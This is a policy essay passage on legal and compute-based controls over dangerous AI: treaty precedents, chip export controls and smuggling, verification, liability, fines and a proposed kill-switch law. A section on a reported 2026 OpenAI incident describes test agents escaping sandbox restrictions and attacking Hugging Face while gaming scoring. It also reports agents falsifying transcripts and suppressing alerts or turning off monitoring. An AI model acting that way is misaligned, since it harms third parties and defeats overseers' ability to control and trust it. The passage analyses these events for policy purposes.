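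Other governments knew about Pakistan's and North Korea's nuclear programmes years before the first tests. They failed to stop them because they would not accept the consequences. Stopping Pakistan meant losing an ally against the Soviet Union, and stopping North Korea might have meant a war that devastated Seoul. Detecting a forbidden AI project would help only if some government were willing to act.

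### A hidden weapons programme and a hidden experiment

In 1972 the Soviet Union, Britain and the United States were among the first to sign the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans the development and possession of germ weapons. The convention had no inspectors. The Soviet government then expanded its weapons programme, using a civilian organisation called Biopreparat as cover. The programme eventually employed tens of thousands of people.

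In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and many Western scientists found this believable. Better evidence of a Soviet biological weapons programme came in 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, a senior Biopreparat scientist, defected to Britain. In 1992, 20 years after the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, Russian President Boris Yeltsin admitted that the programme had existed.

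The government responsible for enforcing the ban on biological weapons was secretly building them. Its programme was easier to hide than a nuclear one because laboratories that study disease for medicine and for war can look much alike. The Biological Weapons Convention still has no inspection system, since talks to create one failed in 2001. It probably discouraged other states from building such weapons, but nobody can be sure how many are complying.

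A lone scientist can also evade a rule. In November 2018 the Chinese researcher He Jiankui announced that he had edited the genes of twin girls as embryos to make them resistant to HIV. A third child with edited genes was born the following year. Doctors already had safer ways to prevent a father with HIV from infecting his children. Chinese guidelines had prohibited using edited embryos to start a pregnancy since 2003, but they set no clear criminal penalty.

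A Chinese court sentenced He Jiankui in December 2019 to three years in prison and fined him three million yuan, then about $430,000. In 2021 China made implanting gene-edited embryos a crime, with a maximum sentence of seven years. His punishment could not undo the edits, which the children will carry for life and could pass on to their own. It may have deterred others, partly because a scientist who wants recognition has to announce the work. A criminal or an intelligence service that wanted a dangerous AI model would have good reason to keep it secret.

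### What made control possible

| Case | How visible was the work? | How many suppliers? | Was there a substitute? | What did a violation do? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CFCs | Air samples revealed emissions, after a delay | 13 groups made about 75% | Yes, at moderate cost | Slightly slowed the ozone layer's recovery |
| Nuclear weapons | Reactors and enrichment plants are large, but states have hidden some | Few for the key equipment | For some states, a powerful ally's protection | Added another nuclear-armed state |
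| Biological weapons | Laboratories resembled civilian ones | Many | Other weapons | Created a secret arsenal, and a leak killed at least 66 people |
| Gene-edited babies | It looked like ordinary fertility treatment | Many | Yes, for preventing HIV | Affected three children |

Control worked best for CFCs, which had a few large suppliers and an acceptable substitute, and worst for germ weapons, which needed no distinctive supplies. Nuclear weapons fall in between. They have no full substitute, but the necessary material is scarce and hard to make, which has given other states time to bargain with a country before it could build a bomb. Four cases are too few to show which of these features matters most, and politics differed greatly between them.

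None of these violations wiped out humanity, so the cases do not test the most extreme version of the determined-builder argument. A treaty that fails once in 17 tries may work very well for an industrial gas but may be useless against a system that could kill billions the first time anyone builds it. Whether that objection applies to AI depends on how dangerous the system is, which we cannot learn from history. If one violation would probably do damage closer to that of a hacking tool than to extinction, reducing the number of builders is worthwhile even if a few remain.

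### How far do these cases apply to AI?

The cases are not a fair sample, because every case in the first *Late lessons* volume was a danger that governments had neglected. The editors asked industry representatives for examples of precaution that proved needless, but received none they considered suitable. Successful early action is also hard to recognise. In the 1970s, for example, scientists feared that large fleets of supersonic airliners would damage the ozone layer. The United States abandoned its own supersonic airliner, and no more than 40 of the British-French and Soviet models flew, so nobody can observe what hundreds would have done.

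The bias runs the other way for hidden builders, because historians can count only the secret programmes that someone discovered. If Pasechnik had not defected and the Soviet Union had survived, the country might still look like a successful case of biological disarmament.

AI is also developing much faster than any of these technologies did. Governments signed a treaty 28 months after scientists reported the ozone hole. In that time, the time horizon of AI models would grow about twentyfold, even at METR's slower, long-run rate. The treaty's negotiators did not have to worry about their subject changing, because CFCs were the same chemicals in 1987 as in 1985.

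Some differences make AI easier to control. An asbestos ban leaves the old asbestos in millions of buildings, while a company can withdraw a model on its own servers within minutes. For many purposes, there are also substitutes for a dangerous model. A law against models that help people make viruses would still let companies sell models that write software or summarise documents. AI companies might accept such a law more readily if they could keep most of their revenue, as CFC producers did.

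Substitutes would help less in a dispute over AI's general ability. Companies and governments want more capable models because they are useful for almost everything, including war, and a weaker model cannot replace a stronger one in a race. In that respect, frontier AI is more like nuclear weapons than CFCs, and it is even harder to restrict because it also earns its builders a great deal of money.

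AI differs from nuclear weapons and CFCs most in how easily it can be copied. A country that obtains one nuclear bomb must still produce the material for a second, and about 2% of the CFC-11 in the air disappears each year. Published model weights can be copied indefinitely and do not decay, so a treaty on AI would have to prevent dangerous weights from getting out even once, whereas the Montreal Protocol could tolerate occasional violations.

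Inspectors also could not rely on air samples, which exposed the CFC-11 producers, because training a model leaves no chemical trace that a station in another country could pick up. They would have to look for data centres, electricity use and chip shipments, and do it much faster than the five years it took to discover the CFC-11.

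## What does a builder of frontier AI need that governments can control?

Governments can find and withhold compute more easily than anything else a developer needs to train a frontier model. Researchers can carry their knowledge abroad, and anyone can copy data or code, but advanced chips are physical objects that only a few companies know how to make. A frontier developer needs tens of thousands of them, housed in buildings that use as much electricity as a town.

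Analysts compare different chips by converting them into H100-equivalents, meaning the number of Nvidia H100s (a chip first shipped in 2022) with the same peak speed. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* gives a sense of the sums involved. The first building of this Chinese data centre holds about 19,000 H100-equivalents, uses 42 megawatts and cost about $1.6 billion. Each H100-equivalent can perform about 2 × 10¹⁵ operations a second at most. If the chips averaged a third of that speed, the time they would need to reach the FRONTIER Act's threshold of 10²⁶ operations would be:

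10²⁶ ÷ (19,000 × 2 × 10¹⁵ × ⅓) ≈ 7.9 million seconds, or about 91 days

Few criminals could afford such a building or keep it secret. But 10²⁶ operations is no longer a large amount of computation for a leading company. The world's largest AI data centre in August 2024 would have needed about three weeks to perform them, and today's largest would need about a day and a half.

### The chip supply chain

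The Dutch company ASML makes the lithography machines that print circuits on silicon for leading chips, and Tokyo Electron of Japan makes other tools that chip factories need. TSMC, in Taiwan, uses such equipment to make the processors that Nvidia designs. *As the West mulls slowing AI down, will China follow suit* (Hajdari, 2026) puts Nvidia's share of the world's AI graphics processors at roughly 90%. Each processor also needs high-bandwidth memory, stacked chips that supply data fast enough to keep it from sitting idle. Samsung and SK Hynix, both South Korean, are among the few companies that make this memory well. Manufacturers package the processor and memory together, and firms such as Supermicro build the packages into servers.

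American law applies to much of this chain outside the United States. Under the foreign direct product rules, certain goods made abroad need an American export licence if their makers used American technology, software or equipment. Advanced chip factories all depend on some of it, so a Taiwanese company may need permission from Washington to make a chip for a Chinese customer. *A Costly Illusion of Control*, a critical history of these controls in the Cairo Review, describes how the first large package in October 2022 drew Japan and the Netherlands into the dispute against their will.

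The rules work best where there is only one supplier. Without the most advanced lithography machines, China's leading chip manufacturer, SMIC, fits about half as many transistors into a given area as TSMC does. Epoch AI does not expect Chinese-made machines to change this before 2030.

Memory is a tighter limit for now. Before the United States restricted sales in December 2024, Chinese firms stockpiled more than 10 million stacks of foreign memory, enough for one to two million of Huawei's AI chips. Epoch AI expects them to use up the stockpile in 2026. Buyers who anticipate a control can delay its effect by stockpiling, which is a reason to impose it before it seems urgent.

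### How far behind is China?

Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, will make about 1.5 million of them in 2026, compared with Nvidia's 5.9 million. Huawei's chips are also much weaker, so Epoch AI estimates its total output at 880,000 H100-equivalents, less than 4% of Nvidia's 23 million. If Huawei could use only Chinese-made memory, its output might stay around 1% of Nvidia's until 2028.

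Satellite images also show the gap. In November 2026 Epoch AI's *AI data centers* estimated that the whole Horinger site had a capacity of about 81,000 H100-equivalents, or 7% of that of Colossus 2, SpaceX's data centre in Tennessee. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* describes a larger Chinese site, in Inner Mongolia, with about 123,000 H100-equivalents, still only about a tenth of Colossus 2. Both Chinese sites seem to run mainly on Huawei's Ascend 910C. When analysts took one of these chips apart, they found processors made by TSMC and memory from South Korea, so even Chinese-branded chips depend partly on foreign parts.

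Even so, Chinese developers are starting to depend on Huawei. DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 of Huawei's newer Ascend 950DT chips in Inner Mongolia, according to TechNode (2026), though the schedule depends on how many Huawei can make. That would be about half of the 320,000 or so that Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce this year. In live-use figures that DeepSeek published on 1 December, each Huawei chip earned about 37% as much per hour as an unnamed competitor's chip, according to Lianhe Zaobao's *DeepSeek公开华为晶片推理数据 国产算力商业化提速*.

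DeepSeek wants these chips to run its models and does not currently plan to train on them. It tried to train an earlier model on Huawei chips, but could not complete a run even with help from Huawei's engineers, and went back to Nvidia. But Meituan, a Chinese delivery company, says it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 domestic chips. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* examines this claim. If the claim is true, domestic chips can already support a large training run, though doing so takes extra time and effort.

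### Smuggling

Many restricted chips have reached China despite export controls. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought in 660,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, about a third of China's total compute, with a plausible range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Indictments and press investigations account for nearly 300,000, although courts have not yet tested most of the allegations. The range is wide mainly because nobody knows what share of the smuggling has been uncovered, and Epoch AI allowed for anything from 10% to 80%.

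Customs records also suggest a large trade. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*.

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December 2026 that he believed smugglers were getting computers with Nvidia chips into China. The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026) reports that he said it happened far down the supply chain, among "our customers' customers' customer". He denied that Nvidia had knowingly diverted chips or broken export law. Nvidia had found no proof that Megaspeed, a Singapore data centre company under investigation, had smuggled chips, but Huang said Nvidia was still looking into it. Nvidia's general counsel had barred sales to Megaspeed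 in June 2025, according to Business Today's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang faces bipartisan Senate fury over chip smuggling*.

Developers can also use chips without importing them. At the hearing, the committee's chairman, Tim Scott, cited reports of Chinese developers renting advanced chips in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). For years American rules generally allowed this. According to Kasanmascheff, in *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*, exporters have needed a licence since 19 November 2026 to ship chips to some overseas data centres that supply a lot of computing power to Chinese companies. Since then, some operators have also needed a licence to start serving such companies with chips they already own.

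Export controls can limit a country's total compute even if some chips are smuggled, but to prevent a single training run they must let almost no chips through. The estimated 660,000 H100-equivalents smuggled came to about 3% of the world's AI compute, so the United States kept a large lead in total. But they would fill 34 buildings like Horinger's first one, each able to train a model above the FRONTIER Act's threshold in three months.

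### The bills before Congress

On the day of the hearing, Scott agreed to attach three bills to the defence bill that Congress has passed every year for half a century. In *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, Eastland describes what the three bills would do.

| Bill | Main effect |
|---|---|
| AI Overwatch Act | Blocks sales of chips as good as Nvidia's Blackwell generation to China for at least 18 months, and restricts remote use of such chips abroad |
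| Chip Security Act | Has the Commerce Department require a way to track the location or inventory of advanced chips sent abroad |
| Match Act | Has officials negotiate with allies over chipmaking tools, then apply American controls to the allies' companies |

The Match Act covers the part of the supply chain that China finds hardest to replace, but it would require the most from allies. ASML expects about 20% of its revenue this year to come from China. Negotiators have softened the bill so that foreign companies could still repair restricted machines already in China with US permission.

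Tracking would address the problem Huang described, that Nvidia loses track of its chips after a few sales. An industry group that includes Nvidia had called tracking untested and possibly infeasible. On 30 November, three days before the hearing, Nvidia announced that it would require specialised AI cloud companies outside the United States to run software that can locate its chips for government audits. The Senate has also passed a separate bill that would pay whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the fines from smuggling cases, according to *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*. Neither measure will do much about chips that are already in China.

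### How long does a compute threshold keep its meaning?

Developers keep finding ways to train an equally good model with less compute. If the amount they need halves every h months, then the amount needed after t months is:

C(t) = C(0) × 2^(−t/h)

Researchers at Epoch AI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology estimated in 2024 that the computing power needed to train a language model to a given level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months.

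A more recent calculation points to the faster end of that range. *United States vs China* (Heffernan, 2026) reports an Institute for Progress estimate that 16 times as much training compute gives a lead of about 13 months. A developer with a sixteenth of the compute would therefore need about 13 months to reach the leader's present level, by improving its methods and buying more chips. Epoch AI found that the computing power of AI chips sold worldwide has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If the follower's compute grew at that rate, better methods would have to supply the remaining sixfold gain, halving the compute needed for the same performance every five months. This is a rough inference from a second-hand figure.

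| Compute needed for the same ability halves every | Share of the original compute needed after two years | Time until a tenth is enough |
|---|---|---|
| 5 months | 1/28 | 17 months |
| 8 months | 1/8 | 27 months |
| 14 months | 1/3 | 47 months |

Suppose a legislature sets a threshold at 10²⁶ operations because models trained with that much compute have a dangerous ability. At the middle rate, developers could build an equally able model two years later with an eighth of the compute, which would put it below the threshold. They could train it in three months on about 2,400 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's list of smuggling cases includes a single $120 million order of that size.

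Meanwhile the threshold would catch more and more harmless models, because companies are using much larger data centres. Epoch AI finds that the record for capacity at one site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. To keep covering the same ability, a regulator would need to lower the threshold, which the FRONTIER Act would not allow. Companies that had grown past the threshold would press the regulator to raise it. At the rates in the table, a threshold is a fair guide to ability for a year or two, and after that a regulator should use it only to decide whom to question and test.

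Developers could also spread a training run over several sites to avoid building a single conspicuous one, but the chips must exchange data constantly, and slow links leave them idle. In December 2025 China opened a research network that joins 40 cities. Introl, a company that sells data centre services, reports in *China's 1,243-Mile AI Supercomputer* that the network is said to reach 98% of the efficiency of a single data centre. That claim alone does not show that anyone can train a frontier model across 40 cities. Even partial success would help a developer hide, because several 10-megawatt buildings attract less attention than one 100-megawatt building, but the developer would still need the same number of chips.

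### Do export controls make China self-reliant sooner?

Critics argue that export controls are counterproductive. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026), in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations*, say that three years of restrictions forced China to build a cheaper, self-sufficient industry and that the gap between American and Chinese models narrowed in that time. Nvidia's CEO, Jensen Huang, told reporters in December 2025 that restrictions had not slowed China (Los Angeles Times, *Why is Nvidia's CEO lobbying Republicans on AI chip sales to China?*, 2025), though Nvidia stood to gain from selling there.

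Cutting Chinese developers off from Nvidia chips could plausibly help Huawei improve its own. Nvidia's chips benefit from software that its customers helped to improve over many years. Developers who cannot buy them have to make Huawei's chips work, and Huawei learns from their complaints. DeepSeek has now published the code it uses to run models on Huawei chips, so smaller companies need not start from nothing. Tom's Hardware puts Nvidia's share of the Chinese market below 60%.

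Graylin and Rosenwasser also point to the American order of June 2026 that made Anthropic withdraw two models. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 the next day, advertising that anyone could run it anywhere. Z.ai must have built that model long before the order, so the order can explain at most the release's timing and marketing. It may still have shown foreign customers that they can suddenly lose access to American models.

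One of their own examples weakens the case. When the United States allowed some sales of Nvidia's H200 chip, the Chinese government discouraged its companies from buying it, although it was better than any they could get at home. China seems to want its own chips even when it can buy American ones, so looser controls might not have slowed its efforts much.

Defenders of the controls reply that China wants self-reliance but has not achieved it. The Council on Foreign Relations calculates that three million H200s would give China more computing power than it could produce for itself until 2028 or 2029. Restrictions on chips give Huawei more customers, but restrictions on lithography machines and memory limit how many chips it can make for them. The objection is therefore much stronger against controls on chips alone than against controls on the whole supply chain. On current figures, the controls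 have deprived China of far more compute than they have prompted it to make.

That could change even if Huawei remains far behind Nvidia. On optimistic assumptions about Chinese memory, Epoch AI thinks Huawei could produce 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030. Nvidia's output that year would probably be many times larger, so the United States would still lead. But Huawei would be making between half and four-fifths as much computing power as Nvidia does in 2026, and by then it would take much less computing power to build a system with any given ability. Controls that preserve the American lead for ten years may therefore prevent China from building a particular dangerous system for only a few years.

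America's lead in models is already shorter than one would expect from its lead in chips. According to Heffernan, the Institute for Progress thinks Chinese developers make up about half of a 13-month lead by copying the outputs of American models, which leaves about six and a half months. Amodei had hoped that denying China chips would gain the democracies a few years.

### What could inspectors check?

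If export controls can only slow a rival state, stopping it requires an agreement, and each side would want proof that the other was complying. Large data centres are the easiest thing to verify. Epoch AI recognises them in satellite images by their cooling equipment, rows of backup generators and electrical substations. At Horinger it saw workers clearing land in October 2023, 20 months before the first building opened. It judged that later buildings were in operation because the colours over their fans were blurred, which shows that the fans are turning, and in one case because cars were parked outside.

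Epoch AI estimated the site's computing power by measuring the cooling units, calculating how much heat they could remove and inferring how much electricity the chips would use. It then compared the result with the capacity of the substation and generators, according to Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips*. Outsiders have used the same method to check American companies. In January 2026 satellite images suggested that Colossus 2 had only 350 megawatts of cooling, although its owner had claimed a capacity of one gigawatt, Tom's Hardware reported.

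A small research group's work from public sources covers an estimated 44% of the world's AI compute. Governments have better satellites, and under an agreement inspectors could also enter data centers, read electricity meters and compare serial numbers with chip factories' records. Because there are so few factories, two governments could count nearly every new chip where it is made, much as nuclear inspectors account for uranium.

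Counting older chips would be harder. Epoch AI's middle estimate is that outsiders have detected about a quarter of the computing power diverted to China. Inspectors working from sales records would start with hundreds of thousands of chips unaccounted for, and a government that wanted to cheat could keep some of them in ordinary buildings.

Satellite images cannot show what a data centre is computing. Epoch AI can say only that ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, "possibly" owns and uses the chips at the larger site in Inner Mongolia. A developer could tell inspectors that its chips were answering customers' questions, then use them at night to train a model. To rule that out, inspectors would need devices or software on the chips to record how they were used, and both governments would have to trust that the records were genuine and did not reveal military or commercial secrets. Location tracking,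 which Congress may soon require, is a first step towards this, but it does not record what a chip does.

Even with perfect records of chips, inspectors could not easily detect that a researcher had found a way to train the same model with a tenth of the compute, or that someone had copied a finished model onto a drive. An agreement could therefore reliably prevent the largest training runs for some years, as long as the parties kept lowering the limit on training compute, but it could not guarantee that nobody had a dangerous model.

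### The diplomacy of 2026

No government has agreed to inspections of this kind. On 17 July Xi Jinping launched the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization in Shanghai with 29 founding members, including Russia, Pakistan and Indonesia. Hajdari notes that the United States, Britain and the European Union did not join as founding members. Xi praised open-source AI and promised developing countries 5,000 training places over five years. The day before the launch, the American secretary of state had told diplomats to promote American AI and counter talk of a technology "kill switch".

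Western efforts have also failed to cover the countries that matter most. In the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, signed on 9 November, six countries and ten companies promised outside testing "where appropriate" and shared warnings about serious incidents. The Next Web reported that the agreement sets no deadlines or common limits, and that neither the United States nor China signed. Two weeks later, according to Al Jazeera, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked governments to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, with independent oversight, but he cannot make them do so.

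China signed the Bletchley Declaration on AI safety in 2023, and in February 2025 it presented its own network of AI safety organisations in Paris. The Cairo Review argues that export controls have since blocked progress towards an international regime, because no set of safeguards can work without China and the controls are designed to hold China back. The controls probably make the Chinese government more suspicious, but the United States could also offer to relax them in return for inspections. Having only a few suppliers makes export controls possible and would make a treaty easier to verify, but that advantage will shrink as China learns to make its own chips.

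### Which builders can governments stop?

Governments have the most power over a company that needs the newest chips and operates within their territory. Such a company may be rich enough to ignore a fine, but it cannot train a frontier model if the government bars Nvidia from selling it chips and orders the power company to cut it off. A hidden project of the same size would have to obtain tens of thousands of chips and tens of megawatts of power without anyone noticing, so for now a private group acting alone has very little chance of building a frontier model in secret.

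The chip controls can only slow China. They leave it with far fewer chips, which also limits how many copies of a model its companies can run at once. But they did not prevent Zhipu from publishing a model that an American developer found comparable to Mythos Preview at building cyberattacks. Smaller states with no chip industry are much more exposed to such controls, because they would have to buy chips from the United States, its allies or China.

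The American government is the hardest for others to restrain. TSMC, ASML and the South Korean memory makers could in principle cut it off as they have cut off China, but their governments depend on American military protection and have shown no sign of wanting them to.

Controls on compute do not stop people who can do harm with models that already exist. The attacker who broke into South Korean banks did not have to train a model. Controls will also become less effective each year against a builder who is content to match what the leading companies could do two or three years earlier, because a few thousand chips may be enough for that.

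## What can law do once a dangerous system exists?

Chip controls do nothing about a model that someone has already trained. According to the determined-builder argument, no other law can undo the result either. No court can reverse a catastrophe, but a company that expects to pay for one may take more care beforehand. A developer may also hold a dangerous system for months before it hurts anyone, and legal action is still possible during that time.

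### Liability for losses nobody can pay

A company that must compensate its victims has a reason to spend money on safety, as long as each dollar saves it more than a dollar in expected damages. The economist Steven Shavell showed in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986) that this incentive weakens when the harm is larger than everything the company owns. A court can take no more than the company's assets, so the company has no financial reason to care about the rest of the loss.

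Suppose a firm worth 10 has an AI system with a 1% chance of causing a loss of 1,000. A safety measure that costs 2 would cut that chance to 0.2%.

| | Without the measure | With the measure | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected loss to society | 10 | 2 | 8 |
| Expected damages the firm pays | 0.1 | 0.02 | 0.08 |

Society would gladly pay 2 to save 8, but the firm would not pay 2 to save 0.08. The most it would spend is:

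(p₀ − p₁) × c × min(A, H)

Here p₀ is the chance of an accident without the measure, p₁ is the chance with it, A is the firm's assets, H is the harm, and c is the chance that a court makes the firm pay. The table sets c at 1. If victims can prove the cause only half the time, c is 0.5 and the firm would spend at most 0.04 on the measure. If the catastrophe leaves no working courts, c is zero and liability gives the firm no reason to prevent it.

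The firm may also start projects that it should abandon. If releasing the system earned the firm 0.5, it would expect to gain 0.4 after paying damages, while society would expect to lose 9.5.

The richest developers would be unable to pay damages only if the losses were very large. At its August 2026 revenue, Anthropic would take in $1 billion, SB 53's threshold for catastrophic damage, in about six days, so liability could deter it from causing a disaster of that size. Liability would do much less to prevent a pandemic that cost trillions, or to deter a start-up from publishing a model that could cause even a modest disaster.

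Governments could require insurance, which would make more money available to compensate victims and give the insurer a reason to check the firm's safety. In the example, the firm would need cover of about 240 on top of its own 10 before savings on premiums covered the cost of the safety measure. It would not buy that much voluntarily, because most of the cover would protect victims rather than its own assets. Insurers might also refuse to sell it, since they have no past AI catastrophes to base a price on and a single catastrophe could bankrupt them. The United States requires nuclear plant operators to buy private insurance and contribute to a shared pool, but together these provide only about $16 billion, and the law caps the operators' liability at that amount.

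The law professor Gabriel Weil proposed another remedy in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024). When a company causes a small harm that could easily have been a catastrophe, a court would add punitive damages for the larger risk the company took. Suppose near misses are 50 times as common as catastrophes, so the safety measure cuts the chance of a near miss from 50% to 10%. If a firm had to pay punitive damages of 5 for a near miss, the measure would save it 2 on average. That would cover the cost of the measure, and the firm could afford the damages.

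Punitive damages for a near miss work only if the near miss comes before the catastrophe and the victims can prove who caused it. The court would also have to estimate how close the accident came to catastrophe, which experts may dispute. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the US Supreme Court said that punitive damages of ten or more times the compensation would seldom be constitutional. A near miss that did $1 million of damage might therefore cost the company less than $10 million in punitive damages, however dangerous it was.

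### How large are the fines?

Fines do not depend on a victim's loss, so a government can impose them before anything terrible happens. The table compares Anthropic's revenue in August 2026 with the maximum fines in three current laws and one bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026).

| Law | Maximum fine | Time Anthropic needs to earn it |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | $1 million per violation | 8 minutes |
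| New York's RAISE Act, as amended | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | 8 to 24 minutes |
| EU AI Act, for general-purpose models | 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher | 11 days |
| AI Kill Switch Act (proposed) | $2 million a day, or $20 million a day for defying an emergency order | 16 minutes or 2.7 hours, for each day of violation |

The state laws mostly deal with disclosure, where bad publicity may matter more than the fine. But a $1 million penalty would hardly deter a company that expected to earn an extra $1 billion by cutting its safety work short. Only the EU's maximum fine, nearly $2 billion at Anthropic's revenue, is large enough to outweigh that gain.

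### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, AI agents running inside OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says the company was testing how well several models could exploit software flaws, using weaker safeguards than in its public products. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI never planned to release.

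OpenAI had meant the agents to work separately, without internet access, but they found ways to get online and leave each other messages. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 joined the attack. They seemed mainly to be looking for information about how the test was scored. Many had tasks that were impossible to complete as intended, and they were trying to get around a check that OpenAI's scoring system did not include.

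OpenAI had several chances to prevent the Hugging Face breach. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message system and getting online without permission. On 4 July, heavy agent activity crashed a shared service. The leaders who handled the crash did not know how much the agents were communicating, and testing resumed after repairs. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed some warnings and failed to act on others.

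Hugging Face detected the attack, stopped it and announced it on 16 July. OpenAI's own security alert came on 19 July, about eight days after the main attack began. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, reports that OpenAI learned its agents were responsible when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some stolen credentials and heard that they had already been cancelled. OpenAI disclosed its role on 21 July.

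A victim can sue only after finding out who caused the harm. In this case OpenAI identified itself, but a less open company might have kept quiet. The records may also be unreliable. METR found that agents had falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, though only on a small scale.

Outside investigators depended on OpenAI too. Two METR employees and a colleague from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at the company. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, although METR says that any removal important to the conclusions is disclosed there. METR also admits that its worry about discouraging companies from inviting investigators in future affected some of its editorial judgements. According to The Decoder, outsiders would need to run the models themselves, interview staff and search the training data to establish the causes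 of such an incident. A law could guarantee investigators that access.

### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI took the research model out of use, encrypted it and restricted researchers' access, according to an update to its first disclosure (OpenAI, 2026). It also paused some training of models intended for release, and its largest planned training run was still on hold in late August. OpenAI kept many other projects paused until they met stricter security requirements.

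OpenAI now monitors the written reasoning of its most capable models whenever they use tools in training or tests. It calculates that this monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. In later experiments, using ChatGPT's normal instructions and surrounding software made the models more than 100 times less likely to attack computer infrastructure. The company therefore already had safeguards that could have greatly reduced the danger, but had left them out to measure what the models could do without them.

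The new controls did not fully work at first. On 20 September an agent in a training run got around its internet restrictions and sent questions to a public chatbot. Monitoring raised an alert, but the run did not stop automatically. Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) reports that staff stopped the run about two and a half hours after a reviewer acknowledged the alert. OpenAI then paused all training, testing and tool use for its most capable models. Training resumed on 1 October without internet access, according to The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*.

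OpenAI has since built a central halt system, which it describes in *Control Room*. The software that runs a model must get permission from this system before the model produces output. If someone decides to stop a job, its output ends within 35 seconds. Output also stops if the halt system breaks down. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) adds that a model must now pass a safety review before it moves from research to use by staff, and another before public release.

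The incident led OpenAI to make expensive changes within weeks, before any court had ruled. But the changes were voluntary, and OpenAI could relax them if a competitor pulled ahead.

### California's lawsuit

California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack on 16 November. The Attorney General of California's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the attack was "entirely foreseeable", because OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. It also alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards, has admitted losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing, and answered subpoenas with little more than blog posts and redacted messages. OpenAI replied that the lawsuit singles it out for a problem every major AI company has found, and that it has been open about what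 happened (CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*).

California is suing OpenAI under two broad laws, one against unfair business practices and one against public nuisances. It wants a judge to order changes at OpenAI and make the company give up profits from the alleged misconduct, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). It also seeks $2,500 from each defendant for each violation, IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* reports. No court has ruled on the claims.

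The size of the penalty would depend on how the court counted violations. If it counted 80 incidents against the two named defendants, the total would be $400,000. If it counted a million people misled by OpenAI's statements, each defendant would owe $2.5 billion. A court order could matter more than either sum, because it could turn OpenAI's voluntary safeguards into legal duties before a worse accident. Old laws could prevent a catastrophe this way after a dangerous system exists, but only if the case ends in time.

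### The AI Kill Switch Act

The AI Kill Switch Act would require large developers to be able to cut off a model's users, stop its output and shut it down completely. It would apply to companies that sell access to systems developed with more than $100 million worth of computing power and earn at least $500 million a year from them. Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* explains that the secretary of homeland security would order the developer to act, because officials could not control the model directly. The developer would have to comply and preserve the model's weights and records. It could appeal, but it would have to obey the order in the meantime.

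The secretary could issue an order only after an incident. It would count as an incident if a system interfered with a shutdown instruction, hid its actions from monitoring or pursued a goal its developer did not intend, even without large damage. An unintended action that killed ten people or did $100 million of damage would also count.

The bill's exception for structured testing might have ruled out an order in July. Government lawyers could argue that the test stopped being controlled when the agents got onto the internet, but the bill does not define "structured testing" clearly enough to settle the question. Congress could fix this by covering any test that affects computers outside the developer's control.

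Critics' charge that the bill is a hasty reaction to the break-in is weak, because the published text is dated 13 July, three days before Hugging Face announced the attack. In Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026), Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, says the government is very unlikely to be able to use such a law quickly enough to stop cyberattacks. He also expects companies to do the minimum the law requires instead of competing on safety.

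Thierer's point about speed is stronger. The attack lasted about two and a half days, and the bill gives developers 15 days to report an incident, so an order from Washington would probably have come after the attack ended. The duty to build a shutdown system in advance could still help, because the developer can use the system without waiting for an order.

Shutdown works only if the developer still controls the system, notices the problem in time and can be sure that nobody is running a copy elsewhere. In July OpenAI could still stop its tests, but it did not notice the attack in time. The bill would not have solved that problem, because it does not expressly require developers to monitor their models. Monitoring can also fail. According to the Associated Press, California's attorney general said OpenAI reported in October that agents used inside the company had been able to suppress alerts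 and turn off monitoring.

### Held by the developer, copied, or out of control

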